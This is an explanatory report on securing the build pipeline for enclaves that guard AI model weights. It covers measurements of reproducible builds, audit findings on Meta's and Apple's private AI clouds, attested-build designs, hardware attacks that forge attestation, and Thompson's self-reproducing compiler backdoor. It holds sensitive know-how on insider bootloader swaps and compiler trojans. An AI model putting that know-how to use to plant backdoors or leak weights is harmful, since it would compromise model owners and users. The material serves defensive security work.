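The researchers drew on *Awesome SGX Open Source*, a list of 232 applications on GitHub, and on Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces, where a search for enclave products turned up 35. They kept projects that run in an enclave or supply part of a program that does. They dropped marketplace products that customers could buy only after talking to the vendor, as well as projects that were unchanged since January 2020, archived by the end of 2025, or marked as unsuitable for production. This left 95 projects from the list and 21 from the marketplaces, with one in both.

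To test a project, the researchers needed its source code with build instructions, and a reference measurement, which could be a published hash or a compiled program from which they could compute one. They compiled the latest release according to the public instructions, extracted the measurement and compared it with the reference. They counted the result as a match only if the hashes were identical. When compilation failed or the hashes differed, they asked the developers for help and tried again.

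Of the 115 projects, 88 could not be tested because they lacked source code, a reference measurement or both. Fifty-nine published source code but no reference measurement, so a rebuilder could compile the program but had nothing to compare the result with. Another 22 published neither, and seven published only a reference measurement.

The researchers compiled 25 of the remaining 27, but two failed because their dependencies were no longer available. Seven produced the right measurement using only public documentation, and three more did after the developers supplied unpublished details. The other 105 of the 115 deployments, or 91%, count as failures.

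That percentage combines two problems, because a project that publishes no reference may still have repeatable builds. Of the 27 projects that the researchers could test, ten matched. That 37% is a fairer estimate of how often a rebuild works when somebody can attempt one, though developers who publish a reference have probably thought about rebuilding more than most.

### Build tools and hardware

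None of the 31 academic projects was reproducible, so Wilde and colleagues set them aside and sorted the other 84 by main build system. Bazel, Nix and Yocto require developers to specify the exact version of every input. Docker, which is more common, builds container images. A project may publish either the finished image or a Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building it.

| Main build system | Projects | Reproduced | Rate |
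|---|---|---|---|
| Bazel, Nix or Yocto | 7 | 3 | 42.9% |
| Ready-made Docker image | 9 | 2 | 22.2% |
| Dockerfile | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| None specified | 57 | 3 | 5.3% |

The differences are statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the groups are small. The highest rate is based on three successes out of seven, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 82%. The comparison also doesn't prove that switching to Nix would fix a team's builds, because teams that already care about reproducibility are more likely to choose such a tool.

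Nix itself could plausibly make builds easier to reproduce, though. One developer told the researchers that a Docker build that installs packages gets whatever versions are current that day, whereas Nix pins every input by its hash.

The hardware seems to matter less. The researchers reproduced four of 14 non-academic projects on AMD's SEV-SNP, six of 65 on Intel's SGX and none of three on Intel's TDX, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

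### Why honest builds differed

A different folder name can be enough to change a rebuilt enclave's measurement. The researchers compiled the SGX version of Microsoft's CCF, a framework for applications that several organisations run together, without trouble, but its measurement didn't match that of Microsoft's build. They had compiled it in a folder with a different name from the one on Microsoft's build server, and compilers often write the folder's path into the finished program, which changes its hash. After the developers supplied the path, the measurements matched.

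Microsoft has since moved CCF to SEV-SNP and documented the build properly. According to Microsoft's *Reproducible Build*, each official release now comes with a file that records the container image, the snapshot time and the source version, plus a script that repeats the build. Wilde and colleagues reproduced the new version without help.

Gramine, which runs ordinary Linux programs inside SGX enclaves, had a similar problem on a larger scale. Its documentation named Ubuntu 22.04 as a build platform, but the developers had built the official release on Debian 11. The researchers got a matching build only by copying that whole environment, including the exact dependencies, compiler settings and environment variables.

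Better documentation would have solved both cases, but it would not be enough for Ternoa, a blockchain project. Its developers said that some of the dependencies needed for an exact copy remain unknown. If so, they probably can't rebuild their own release either.

Other projects rule out a rebuild by design. The SGX enclave of Secret Network, a blockchain platform for confidential programs, includes a secret that only the developers have. Anyone can read the source code, but nobody outside the project can build the same enclave from it, so users have to trust the developers that the two match. The researchers reproduced the newer SEV-SNP version, which does not have this problem. On TDX, they matched the initial measurement and one of the four additional registers. The other three registers differed, and the developers did not reply.

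MongoDB-SGX, a database packaged for enclaves, generates a new certificate during every build. The certificate, which identifies the server on encrypted connections, is part of the measured image, so each build has a different measurement, even on the developers' own machine. The enclave could instead receive its certificate after attestation, as the loader receives its key. Keeping secrets out of the loader's image, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise, therefore also makes the loader easier to rebuild.

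Signal's contact discovery service avoided all these problems. It tells users of the messaging app which of their contacts also use Signal, and it runs inside an SGX enclave so that Signal does not see their address books. Wilde and colleagues reproduced its measurement from public documentation alone. A user who distrusts Signal can do the same, or rely on someone else who has.

For 11 of the 17 projects that never matched, the researchers could not establish the cause because the developers did not reply. They investigated two of these by hand. They found the original folder path in the published program of Mystikos, which also runs Linux applications in SGX, and rebuilt the program with that path, but the hash still differed. For MobileCoin, a payment network, they ruled out the time of the build, the path, the file system and random choices by the compiler, and found no explanation.

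Unexplained mismatches like these could hide a real attack. SUNSPOT's swapped file would have changed the hash of SolarWinds' product, but so would a different folder name. Suppose that tampering always changes the hash and that nobody tampered with any of the 17 projects. Honest builds then fail to match in 17 of 27 cases, or 63%, and a mismatch multiplies the odds of tampering by only

1 / 0.63 ≈ 1.6.

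A rebuilder who estimated a 1% chance of tampering before the test should raise that estimate to about 1.6% after a mismatch, which is hardly enough to stop a release. If honest builds always matched, a single mismatch would require someone to find out what had changed.

### Why developers gave it low priority

Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 maintainers of open-source SGX projects, half of them in academic positions. Only one treated reproducibility as a priority, and that developer's team would not release a version without it. Eight said it had little or no priority in their projects.

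Seven of them took "reproducibility" to mean that others could repeat published results or get the same output from an application, and only three described building the same program from the same source. But ignorance is at most part of the explanation, since five called reproducibility essential for security.

Several developers had more urgent problems. One was still struggling with attestation and getting enclave software to compile at all, and said companies know about the problem but "don't want to invest manpower". Customers seldom push for verification. The developer who prioritized it found that customers think it important until they learn what it involves, and then settle for a checkbox. Another developer expected companies to act only after someone showed them an attack.

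Half of the interviewees complained of limited control over the build environment. In a large company, a central team often runs the build servers, so enclave developers may not be able to fix a path or pin a compiler version themselves. Their code also depends on other projects, and a single library that compiles differently each time can change the enclave's measurement.

The cost of making a build reproducible looks modest compared with what a leak of model weights could cost. One team had a full-time employee spend five or six weeks on it. Another spent perhaps 5% to 10% of its development budget on it over the years. The researchers' four successes on SEV-SNP are evidence against one interviewee's view that virtual-machine enclaves contain so much software that reproducibility is "virtually impossible" to guarantee.

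The interviews are better evidence of developers' reasons than of how common each reason is. The researchers sent 62 invitations and interviewed 12 people, all of whom worked on SGX.

### Closed enclaves inside AI companies

The study provides little evidence about the enclaves that AI companies build for their own models. In the sample, 29 deployments had no published source code, and the study counts them all as failures. The company behind any of these could still rebuild its enclave privately, which is all a model owner needs to catch a corrupted build server.

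The security firm Trail of Bits audited the enclaves in which Meta runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), rated the lack of reproducible images as a high-severity finding. Meta's staff compiled the bootloader, the program that starts the enclave's operating system, by hand and stored it on an internal server, from which it went into the enclave image.

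According to Trail of Bits, a single developer could change such ready-made files without a colleague's review and without leaving a lasting record. The auditors believed that even Meta's own security engineers would probably never discover malicious code planted this way. In the attack they describe, an engineer slips in an altered bootloader during a legitimate update. Colleagues expect the measurement to change, so they approve the new one. In the earlier example, m′ reached the approved list the same way, but here an insider could have done this without breaking into the build server.

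The auditors recommended building every component automatically from stored source code. They also wanted two engineers from independent teams to approve each new measurement, one responsible for the change and the other for checking that the measurement came from a logged, automatic build. Meta replied that it had introduced automatic builds with checks on where each file came from, and was working towards greater reproducibility. Trail of Bits marked the finding as partially resolved. Its later summary of the audit, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), reported that full reproducibility remained challenging for Meta.

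Meta designed this system to withstand its own insiders and hired outside auditors before launch, but the gap was still there. One audit can't establish what other companies do, but there is little reason to assume that a company with a closed enclave and no such audit routinely rebuilds it. A company that can't get its builds to match could instead run the build inside an enclave that signs a statement about the build.

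### AI services that publish their enclaves

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper updated in October 2026, says that Meta records the hash of each finished program in a log kept by the internet company Cloudflare and releases the programs to eligible researchers for inspection. Meta keeps the models and their standing instructions private. Researchers may wait up to about 90 days for programs containing security fixes that Meta has agreed not to disclose yet. That delay may be acceptable if the aim is to catch a dishonest operator eventually, but a program needs to run only once to leak model weights.

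Apple takes a similar approach with Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the system would also run in Google's data centres, and promised to publish all its binaries (finished programs) for public inspection. The announcement does not promise that outsiders will be able to rebuild them from source. According to the forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds for their systems.

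Researchers can examine published programs, and publishing them makes it harder to serve one victim a special version. But the security firm NCC Group (2025), which also reviewed Meta's system, concluded that full verifiability would require all files and programs to be open-source and covered by attestation.

Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in enclaves, says in its current documentation that its enclave's virtual-machine image is byte-for-byte reproducible, and tells users how to rebuild it. Tinfoil's *Publish, Audit, Attest* (2025) described an earlier stage, when the company was still working on reproducible builds. GitHub's build service compiled the public source code and recorded the resulting measurements in a public log. Users could look up which source version a measurement belonged to, but they had to trust GitHub to compile the code honestly.

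This is the company's own claim, and Tinfoil is not among the 27 projects that Wilde and colleagues tried to rebuild. The claim also covers only part of what runs in the enclave. According to Tinfoil, the model-serving program runs on top of the virtual-machine image in a separate container, which a measured configuration file specifies. The enclave loads the weights from disk after it starts and checks them against a hash in the same file. A matching rebuild of the virtual-machine image therefore does not show that anyone has rebuilt the model-serving program, which handles the weights.

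How far back a rebuild goes also affects what tampering it can detect. Lebon (2026), describing Red Hat's container images in *Reproducible builds in Project Hummingbird*, writes that reproducible builds make it impossible for a builder to slip malware into an image undetected, which is true of malware added while the image is assembled. Tinfoil's image is a reduced version of Ubuntu, which distributes most of its software as precompiled packages. If a rebuild downloads those packages and checks their hashes, it repeats only the assembly, and would miss a backdoor compiled into a package or added by a corrupted tool used in both the original build and the rebuild.

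## Running the build inside an enclave

If a team's untampered builds never match, the team can't detect tampering by rebuilding, but it can protect the one build it runs by compiling inside an enclave. The hardware then signs a statement that links the source code to the output. Hugenroth and colleagues presented a full design for this in 2025 and called it an attestable build. To check the result, a user verifies a signature and compares a few hashes, which is much faster than recompiling the program.

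### From a known image to a signed statement

The build starts from an enclave image that contains an operating system, the compiler and other build tools, and a small supervising program. Because the image is public, anyone can inspect it and compute its measurement in advance.

When a developer requests a build, an ordinary program on the host starts a fresh enclave from this image. The supervisor then opens a sandbox inside the enclave. Programs in the sandbox have little access to anything outside it. Before any code from the repository runs, a program in the sandbox downloads a snapshot of the repository, including the build scripts, hashes the snapshot and passes the hash to the supervisor. The supervisor accepts only one source hash per build and ignores any later attempt to replace it.

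Only then do the project's build scripts run. When they finish, the sandbox sends the supervisor a hash of the output, and the supervisor asks the hardware to sign three values together:

(b, h, a)

where b is the measurement of the builder's image, h the hash of the source snapshot and a the hash of the output. The host publishes the signed statement in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. It then destroys the enclave, so an attacker can't leave anything behind for the next build.

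For the loader in the earlier example, h covers the source S, and also the dependencies D if the repository contains copies of them or a lockfile with their exact versions and hashes. The toolchain T is part of the builder's image, so b covers it. An AI company could approve a loader only if it comes with a signed statement in which b belongs to an accepted builder and h matches the source that the reviewers read. A file swap like the one at SolarWinds would then fail, because an intruder on the host can't change files inside the enclave, and an altered builder image would have a different b.

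The key server may check a measurement that differs from the output hash. Imamura notes that, for an SGX enclave, the builder has to derive the measurement from the output with a separate tool. Packaging should also happen inside the builder, or an attacker could alter the image after the attested part of the build.

Downloads during the build are another possible gap. Hugenroth and colleagues allow build scripts to use the internet and rely on pinned hashes to catch altered files. If a script fetches the current version instead, neither h nor b identifies what it received. The sandbox can keep a signed log of all network traffic, which would help investigators afterwards. For a program as sensitive as the loader, it is safer to copy every dependency into the repository and build offline.

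### Why the build needs a sandbox

Build scripts can run any command, so the enclave has to execute code that its designers have never seen. The hardware shields the enclave from the host but doesn't shield one program inside the enclave from another. Attestation doesn't solve this, because the launch measurement covers only the enclave's initial state.

Without a sandbox, a malicious build script could overwrite the source hash recorded by the supervisor. The hardware would then sign a statement that the program was built from clean source, when it was actually built from something else.

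An enclave within the enclave would be a stronger barrier, but current hardware doesn't support this, so Hugenroth and colleagues use a software sandbox. They tested a standard container system, containerd, and a hardened one, gVisor, which intercepts every request a program makes to the operating system. Users therefore have to trust the sandbox as well as the hardware. If a build script could escape the sandbox, the signed statement would no longer be reliable.

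The output hash needs less protection. If a script reports the hash of some other file, the hash won't match the program the user receives. If the script delivers a program it didn't compile from the source, the instruction to do so is in the repository snapshot, where a reviewer can find it.

### How much the enclave slows a build

The prototype runs on AWS's enclaves and has fewer than 5,000 lines of code. It works with GitHub's build service, and a typical project has to change fewer than ten lines of its build configuration.

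The researchers deliberately chose difficult programs. Debian, a Linux distribution that has worked on reproducible builds for over a decade, had reduced its share of unreproducible packages from 6.1% in its 2017 release to 2.0% in its 2023 release. Five of the test programs (ipxe, hello, gprolog, scheme48 and neovim) were among the packages that were still unreproducible. The others included the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler, the cryptographic library libsodium and XZ Utils. The prototype built them all, and Clang needed no changes to its source or build scripts.

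| Build | Sandbox on an ordinary server | Enclave, standard sandbox | Enclave, hardened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test programs | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 14 min |
| Clang, compiling only | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
| neovim, compiling only | 185 s | 167 s | 312 s |

The standard sandbox added 14% to the total build time and the hardened one added 62%. These figures exclude the time to load and start each enclave, which averaged 42 seconds. That delay makes up most of the build time for a program like hello, which compiles in about a second, but a build service can avoid it by starting some enclaves in advance. The researchers think neovim compiled faster in the enclave because the enclave holds everything in memory.

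A team that releases its loader twice a year would hardly notice even an extra hour, so it should use the hardened sandbox. By comparison, one enclave team in Wilde and colleagues' study spent weeks making its build reproducible. The experiments measured only whether builds worked and how long they took, and did not include attempts to break out of the sandbox.

### What the formal proof covers

Hugenroth and colleagues also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches a mathematical model for steps an attacker could take to break a stated property. They modelled four attacks: changing the source code, changing the files the build uses or produces, replacing the builder's image, and passing off a copied repository as the original. In each case, Tamarin found a successful attack when the user skipped the relevant check and none when the user performed it.

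The proof assumes that the enclave hardware works, that nobody can forge its signed statements, and that users would notice tampering with the log. It covers the exchange of messages but not the code of the supervisor or sandbox, and it can't establish that the source code is harmless.

Some of the proved properties are also weak. The source code property is that the code matches the recorded hash once a verifier has checked it against that hash, which nearly restates the check. The proof is useful evidence that the protocol has no missing step, but most of the practical risk comes from the proof's assumptions.

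### Builders from several vendors

A single attested build depends on the company that made the hardware. Hugenroth and colleagues propose to reduce this dependence by running one reproducible build in several enclaves, for example on Intel, AMD and Arm hardware. If the outputs have hashes a₁, a₂ and a₃, a user accepts the program only if

a₁ = a₂ = a₃.

Suppose AMD is the only honest vendor. Its enclave then outputs the true result of the build, and the other two outputs are correct because they match it. The user doesn't need to know which vendor was honest. Two dishonest vendors could block a release by producing a mismatch, but they couldn't get a tampered program accepted.

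This would also improve on ordinary rebuilding, where users can rarely tell what machines the independent rebuilders used. Several rebuilders might run processors with the same backdoored firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip). Users could check signed statements from different vendors' enclaves to see whether the rebuilders shared firmware.

The scheme requires the program to build reproducibly, and attested builds were meant to avoid that work. It also protects only against bad hardware, because the three enclaves can still share a corrupt compiler or library. It remains a proposal, since the prototype ran only on AWS.

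### Kettle and dstack

Arko and Asad's Kettle runs on AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, where a key from the chipmaker signs the statement. AWS owns the machines its enclaves run on, supplies the hypervisor and vouches for the result, so a customer who distrusts AWS gains less from using them.

Kettle keeps a more detailed list of inputs. It hashes the source, the lockfile, every dependency, and the compiler and other build tools, then combines these hashes into one. It puts the combined hash in a record with the hashes of the outputs, and the hardware signs a statement containing the record's hash. If a compiler version later turns out to be corrupt, an auditor can search the records for every program built with it.

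One weakness in the list comes from Git, which stores the source. Git identifies files with SHA-1, an old hash function, and researchers have produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Kettle records two related Git hashes, which makes it harder to substitute a different file with a matching hash. Arko and Asad say that hashing each file with a newer function would remove this weakness.

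Kettle can also keep the source secret from whoever runs the build machine. The developer first checks the builder's attestation, then sends the source over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. An AI company with a closed-source loader could use this to rent a builder from another company, so that its own staff don't control the build machine.

However, Kettle has no inner sandbox yet. The program that writes the record shares a virtual machine with the project's build scripts. Arko and Asad plan to add a sandbox, stricter file permissions and a filter on requests to the operating system, but write that the chain of evidence doesn't depend on these extra controls. That is reasonable if the attacker is the host, but less convincing if the attacker can edit build scripts, because a script that took control of the virtual machine could falsify the record before the hardware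 signed it. The Cambridge design is currently stronger against such an insider.

The developers of dstack also build programs inside an enclave. Their own small operating system fetches an exact snapshot of the source, compiles it and packages the result, and the attestation statement includes the measurements. Zhou and colleagues call reproducible builds the gold standard but consider them impractical for many complex applications. They therefore list the operating system as built reproducibly and the key service and network gateway as built in an enclave, although they elsewhere describe the key service's build as reproducible too. They report no build times and describe no sandbox between the build scripts and the rest of the enclave.

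In dstack, key release depends directly on the result of a build, and the rules for the approved list can require several people to sign each addition. An AI company could do the same for its loader, requiring signatures from a reviewer, a build engineer and a security engineer.

### Checking the builder

Using an enclave to certify enclave code seems circular. The builder's measurement identifies its image but, as with the loader, doesn't show what source the image was built from. If a corrupt builder gets onto the list of accepted builders, none of its signed statements can be trusted. Building the builder inside another enclave raises the same problem for that enclave's image.

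The solution is to make the builder itself reproducible. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend this for the first builder image, which should start from as little existing code as possible, but they left this for later work. Their prototype's image is about 1.5 GB and includes the whole toolchain. They did show that the prototype can build the versions of Clang and the Linux kernel used in Ubuntu 24.04, two of the most important parts of such an image.

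Arko and Asad let anyone rebuild a Kettle release and its virtual-machine image from public source, compute the measurement and compare it with the published one. They write that whoever does this must still inspect the source and trust the tools used for the rebuild. Imamura also accepts a builder whose finished program is public, since outsiders can then at least examine it.

Attested builds do not fully replace reproducible builds, because the builder itself must still be reproducible. They do save work, since one team can make a builder reproducible and any number of projects that would be hard to reproduce can then use it. Rebuilding the builder also requires a compiler, which raises the question of where the first trusted tools come from.

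The circularity also adds hardware risk mainly when the builder runs on different hardware or at a less secure site. A model owner who keeps weights in enclaves already relies on the chipmaker. An attacker who can forge attestation statements for the hardware that the key server accepts can request the weight key without corrupting any build. If the key server accepts only known processors in particular data centres, as Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest, a builder elsewhere would need a similar restriction.

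### Attacks on the hardware

A builder needs less from its hardware than a loader does. It has no weights to keep secret, and many published attacks on enclaves only read data, which doesn't make the builder's statements false. An attacker has to change the build while it runs or forge the statement. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that interfering with builds requires lasting access to many machines. This argument is weaker when the software being built is a loader, because one corrupted build is enough and an insider may know when and where that build will run.

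Researchers have found attacks that change what runs in an enclave. BadRAM, published in 2025, let an attacker on AMD's SEV-SNP run one image while presenting the measurement of another. Two attacks from 2024, WeSee and Heckler, also broke the integrity of virtual-machine enclaves. Firmware or operating system updates have since fixed all three.

In reply, Hugenroth and colleagues point out that the signed statement includes the firmware version, which BadRAM could not forge. Once a fix is available, users can reject statements from older firmware and rebuild the affected programs on updated machines. They also cite a count of known ways for a host to attack SEV-SNP enclaves between 2019 and June 2024: 17 firmware bugs, three hardware vulnerabilities and four design issues, all since mitigated. They know of no successful attack on AWS's enclaves but acknowledge that researchers have less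 access to that hardware.

That reply no longer holds for some chips. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the root secret from which first-generation SEV-SNP processors derive their attestation keys. AMD gives each firmware version its own signing key so that old firmware can't pass for new. An attacker with the root secret could derive the key for up-to-date firmware and sign with it, so checking the version would no longer help. A key server or build verifier should not accept statements from these processors without other evidence.

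Physical attacks have also become cheap. Imamura discusses TEE.fail, which can extract the signing keys of current enclave platforms with less than $1,000 of equipment, allowing an attacker to forge statements. The paper recommends having a neutral third party host the builder, such as a cloud provider with tightly controlled data centres. By this rule, an AI company worried about its own staff should not keep the builder where its build engineers have physical access to it.

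If a chip model's security is completely broken, Hugenroth and colleagues would revoke everything built on it and rebuild on newer hardware. This works well for ordinary software because it stops users from installing more corrupt copies. But for a loader, the revocation may come after the weight key has leaked.

Rebuilding can itself give an attacker an opening. As Imamura explains, a program that doesn't build reproducibly gets a new measurement each time it's rebuilt, so the team has to deploy the new version as well as obtain a new statement. After a serious hardware flaw, staff might have to approve many new measurements in a hurry, making it easier for an attacker to slip in a malicious one. A reproducible loader would keep its old measurement and need only a new statement.

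### Policy checks before code is registered

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues propose a public ledger, Microsoft's Code Transparency Service, that can refuse to register code that doesn't meet a policy. A policy can require a build to run in a specified container inside an enclave and to come with a valid attestation statement. If the key server accepts only registered loaders, an engineer can't get a key for a loader that wasn't built this way.

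The prototype recorded attested builds of several existing projects, including OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and Triton, a server program for running AI models. These large builds downloaded hundreds of packages but required changes to only a few lines of their build instructions. The researchers also recommend deterministic build tools, so that an auditor can repeat a build.

Microsoft now has a related service called Signing Transparency. According to Microsoft's documentation, entries typically include the source version, compiler versions and hashes of the finished programs. The only claims required in every entry are who signed it, what it describes, its security version and its content type. A registered program has therefore passed whatever policy applied to it, but has not necessarily gone through an attested build. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital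 Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general design, which is now an internet standard.

### Faithful builds of harmful code

If the source code is harmful, an attested build produces a harmful program with an accurate attestation. Arko and Asad acknowledge that the same applies to a harmful library, since the record shows which version went into the program but not whether that version is safe. Zhou and colleagues also say that code audits remain essential. An insider who gets code that leaks data past the reviewers, or a patient outsider who puts such code into a library, doesn't need to attack the builder.

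When someone discovers a bad library, investigators can use the log to identify the programs built with it, and the model owner can remove those programs' measurements from the approved list. The source hash also covers the repository's history, including any developers' signatures on their changes, so investigators can see whose key signed the harmful change. Hugenroth and colleagues believe that attested builds would also have forced the attacker in the xz-utils case to put a hidden build file into the public repository.

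This may deter an employee who expects to be identified, but it is much less of a deterrent to an outsider with a false identity or anyone who can disappear before the discovery.

Imamura proposes running automated audits inside an enclave to add evidence about the source code. The hardware signs the results together with the same source hash that appears in the build statement, so a company can show outsiders that its closed-source code passed a particular test. The prototype ran Bandit, a security scanner, on a Python script. A pass means only that this tool, with these settings, found no problems. A developer could also run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, so the party relying on them should specify in advance which audits it requires.

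A corrupt compiler in the builder's image is harder to deal with. Its bytes are part of the measurement b, so every statement correctly identifies it. The enclave also protects it from interference while it adds a leak to the loader. Imamura acknowledges that such a toolchain defeats the guarantee and relies on public inspection of the builder to find it. But inspectors who read only the compiler's source will miss a backdoor that exists only in its binary.

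## Thompson's compiler

Recompiling a corrupt compiler from clean source may not remove its backdoor. In 1974, Paul Karger and Roger Schell evaluated the security of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force and described how this could happen. They recall in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that Multics was then the most secure system the industry offered.

### A trap door in the Multics compiler

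The evaluators planted a harmless backdoor, which they called a trap door, on the MIT machine where developers worked on Multics, to see whether anyone would notice. Honeywell, the manufacturer, shipped it to the Pentagon with the rest of the system. The published evaluation contained a hint about the backdoor, but nobody found it until about a year later, when an odd error revealed it during a security audit at General Motors.

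That backdoor was a change to a compiled file, so recompiling the file from clean source would have removed it. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to deliver the source code for this purpose. Karger and Schell described an attack that would survive recompilation, though they did not build it. The Multics compiler was written in PL/I, the language it compiled. A corrupted version could add a backdoor whenever it compiled part of the operating system. When somebody recompiled the compiler, the corrupted version could recognise the source and insert the same corruption into the new copy.

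The idea later influenced the US government's criteria for secure computers. Class A1 required developers to generate new versions from source with a compiler under strict configuration control, so that nobody could change it informally. Such control makes a compiler harder to corrupt, but it doesn't reveal existing corruption.

### Thompson's three stages

Ken Thompson, who developed Unix with Dennis Ritchie, read about the idea in the Air Force's evaluation and built a working example. He explained it in his Turing Award lecture in October 1983, published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). The lecture has three stages.

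The first is a program that prints its own source code. It stores most of its text once and uses it twice, as instructions and as material to print, so it doesn't need to contain an endless series of copies of itself. Thompson points out that such a program can also carry and reproduce any amount of extra material.

In the second stage, a compiled compiler retains information that has been removed from its source. C programmers write a vertical tab as `\v`, which the compiler has to translate into the number 11. To add support for `\v`, a programmer first writes 11 in the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. The new compiler can translate `\v`, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. After that, the number exists only in the compiled compiler, which copies it into every later version it compiles.

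The third stage combines the two. Thompson made the compiler alter login, the Unix program that checks passwords, so that it would also accept a password he had chosen. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled its own source. He then only had to compile the altered source once, install the result and restore the original source.

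| Compiler in use | Source in | Program out |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean compiler source | Clean compiler |
| Clean | Altered compiler source (once) | Corrupted compiler |
| Corrupted | Clean login source | Login with a backdoor |
| Corrupted | Clean compiler source | Corrupted compiler |
| Corrupted | Any other source | The normal program |

A reviewer who arrives after the second row has happened will find only clean source. To put this in symbols, let s be the clean source of the compiler, C the clean compiler and C′ the corrupted one, and write C(s) for what C produces from s. Then

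C(s) = C  and  C′(s) = C′.

The same source has two stable results, and developers get whichever one they started with. They can't find out which one they have by reading the source more carefully.

### The code Thompson wrote

Thompson told a conference audience in March 2023 that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked him for it. Russ Cox, who led development of the Go programming language, asked him for it that September. *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (Cox, 2023) includes the code with notes on each part. The code is 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, and Cox dates it to between June 1974 and June 1975.

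Cox also ran it on a simulated Unix system of the period. The clean compiler compiled its own source to 10,724 bytes, while the corrupted compiler compiled the same source to 12,918 bytes. The first corrupted copy differed from its parent in six bytes because the compiler had recorded the source file's name, which had changed. The next copy was identical to its parent, so a corrupted compiler can pass a strict test of reproducibility.

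Thompson's attack was simpler than Cox had expected. Cox also wrote a version for the modern Go compiler, and that version survived a rebuild from clean source, so the attack doesn't depend on the simplicity of 1970s compilers.

### What happened at Bell Labs

Thompson's compiler was put into use on another group's system at Bell Labs, where he worked. The people involved remember its end differently. Plotnick (1983), in *Need trojan horse info*, reposted two messages from November 1982. In the first, Ritchie wrote that the backdoor lasted several months, until someone copied a replacement program from another system. In the second, John Mashey, who used one of the affected systems, wrote that the clue was a name in the compiled file that never appeared in the source. He doubted that anyone would have understood what had happened if Thompson hadn't left his files on another machine.

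In a 2021 message quoted in Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, Thompson remembered a different clue, a bug that made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. The other group noticed the growth and experimented until the self-copying broke, but Thompson wasn't sure they ever realised what was happening. Cox, who compared many accounts, accepts the growing file as the clue.

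These are all recollections, the earliest from about seven years after the event, but they agree that the evidence was in the compiled program and not in its source.

Some later stories are wrong. *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (Schneier, 2006) repeats a version in which the compiler also rigged the victims' disassembler, the tool that displays a compiled program's instructions, so they never noticed the backdoor. Mashey's message contradicts this, and the code Cox published alters only login and the compiler. Another rumour was that the backdoor reached BBN, a company outside Bell Labs. Thompson denied it, and Cox found that the technical details didn't fit.

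### How the backdoor can fail

A corrupted compiler has to recognise the programs it alters. Thompson's code looked for particular lines of source, and Cox found that it would not have worked on the previous edition of Unix, where the compiler's source was slightly different. If someone rewrites the compiler so that the corrupted version no longer recognises its source, the next version will be clean, and later versions will be too until someone installs a corrupted copy again.

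Suppose the backdoor has a 95% chance of surviving each new release of the compiler. Its chance of surviving 40 releases is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%.

The 95% figure is illustrative, but it shows why an attacker can't count on a single infection lasting decades in a compiler that changes often.

Enclave teams get less protection than most developers from the constant change that might break the attack by accident. To make their builds repeatable, they may pin one compiler for a long time, and if nobody rebuilds that compiler, the attack can persist without copying itself into a new one. A generic loader that changes only twice a year is also easy for the compromised compiler to keep recognising. Pinning the compiler and keeping the loader stable are still worthwhile practices.

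A defender may also examine the compiled compiler. The backdoor made Thompson's compiler about 20% larger, which a user could have noticed by comparing it with a clean copy. The same number of bytes would be negligible in a modern compiler, which is far larger. Wheeler considers compiled code intractable to review compared with source. An attacker could try to corrupt the inspection tools as well, as in Schneier's version of the story, but would then have more programs to recognise and keep up to date. The defender can also move the file to another machine and inspect it with tools from a different supplier.

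Mashey recalled that an old C compiler could seldom compile the newest compiler source, so his group always had to fetch a new compiled compiler along with the source. Anyone in that position has to accept a program they can't rebuild. The Go project avoids this by building each compiler with an earlier release, going back to one written in C. Cox argues that this rules out a backdoor that exists only in a compiled program, because the Go compiler never has to compile itself. But anyone repeating the process still needs a C compiler for the first step, and that compiler could be corrupt.

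### Trusting the people who wrote it

Thompson concluded from his experiment that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," and added that no amount of checking source code would help. The subtitle of his printed lecture suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software.

Thompson was right about source code, but the rest of his advice is hard to apply. An AI company can't write its own compiler, operating system and chip firmware, and even an in-house compiler would have to start from someone else's tools. Trusting the developers isn't enough either, because honest developers can distribute a corrupted compiler without knowing it. Insiders and patient outsiders are dangerous because their colleagues trust them, and Thompson was a respected colleague of the people he fooled.

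Wheeler accepts that everybody has to trust others. For him, the problem was that users had no practical way to verify independently that a compiler matched its source. This view is more useful because it gives defenders something to test. Thompson's argument rules out tests that look only at source, but not comparisons of compiled programs from independent compilers, which are the basis of Wheeler's countermeasure.

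### XcodeGhost and other infected tools

Attackers have corrupted real development tools, usually by simpler means than Thompson's. In 2015, Chinese developers discovered altered copies of Xcode, Apple's program for building iPhone apps. Apple's installer was almost 3 GB and could be slow to download in China, so some developers got copies from a local file-sharing service. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps*, the shared copies of versions 6.1 to 6.4 contained extra files that added malicious code to apps during the build. The infected apps collected information about the user's device and sent it to the attackers.

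The developers' own source code was clean, and Apple's app review missed the added code. eWeek's *XcodeGhost Malware Takes Aim at Apple App Store* (2015) counted at least 39 affected apps within days, including the messaging app WeChat. The security company FireEye later put the number above 4,000.

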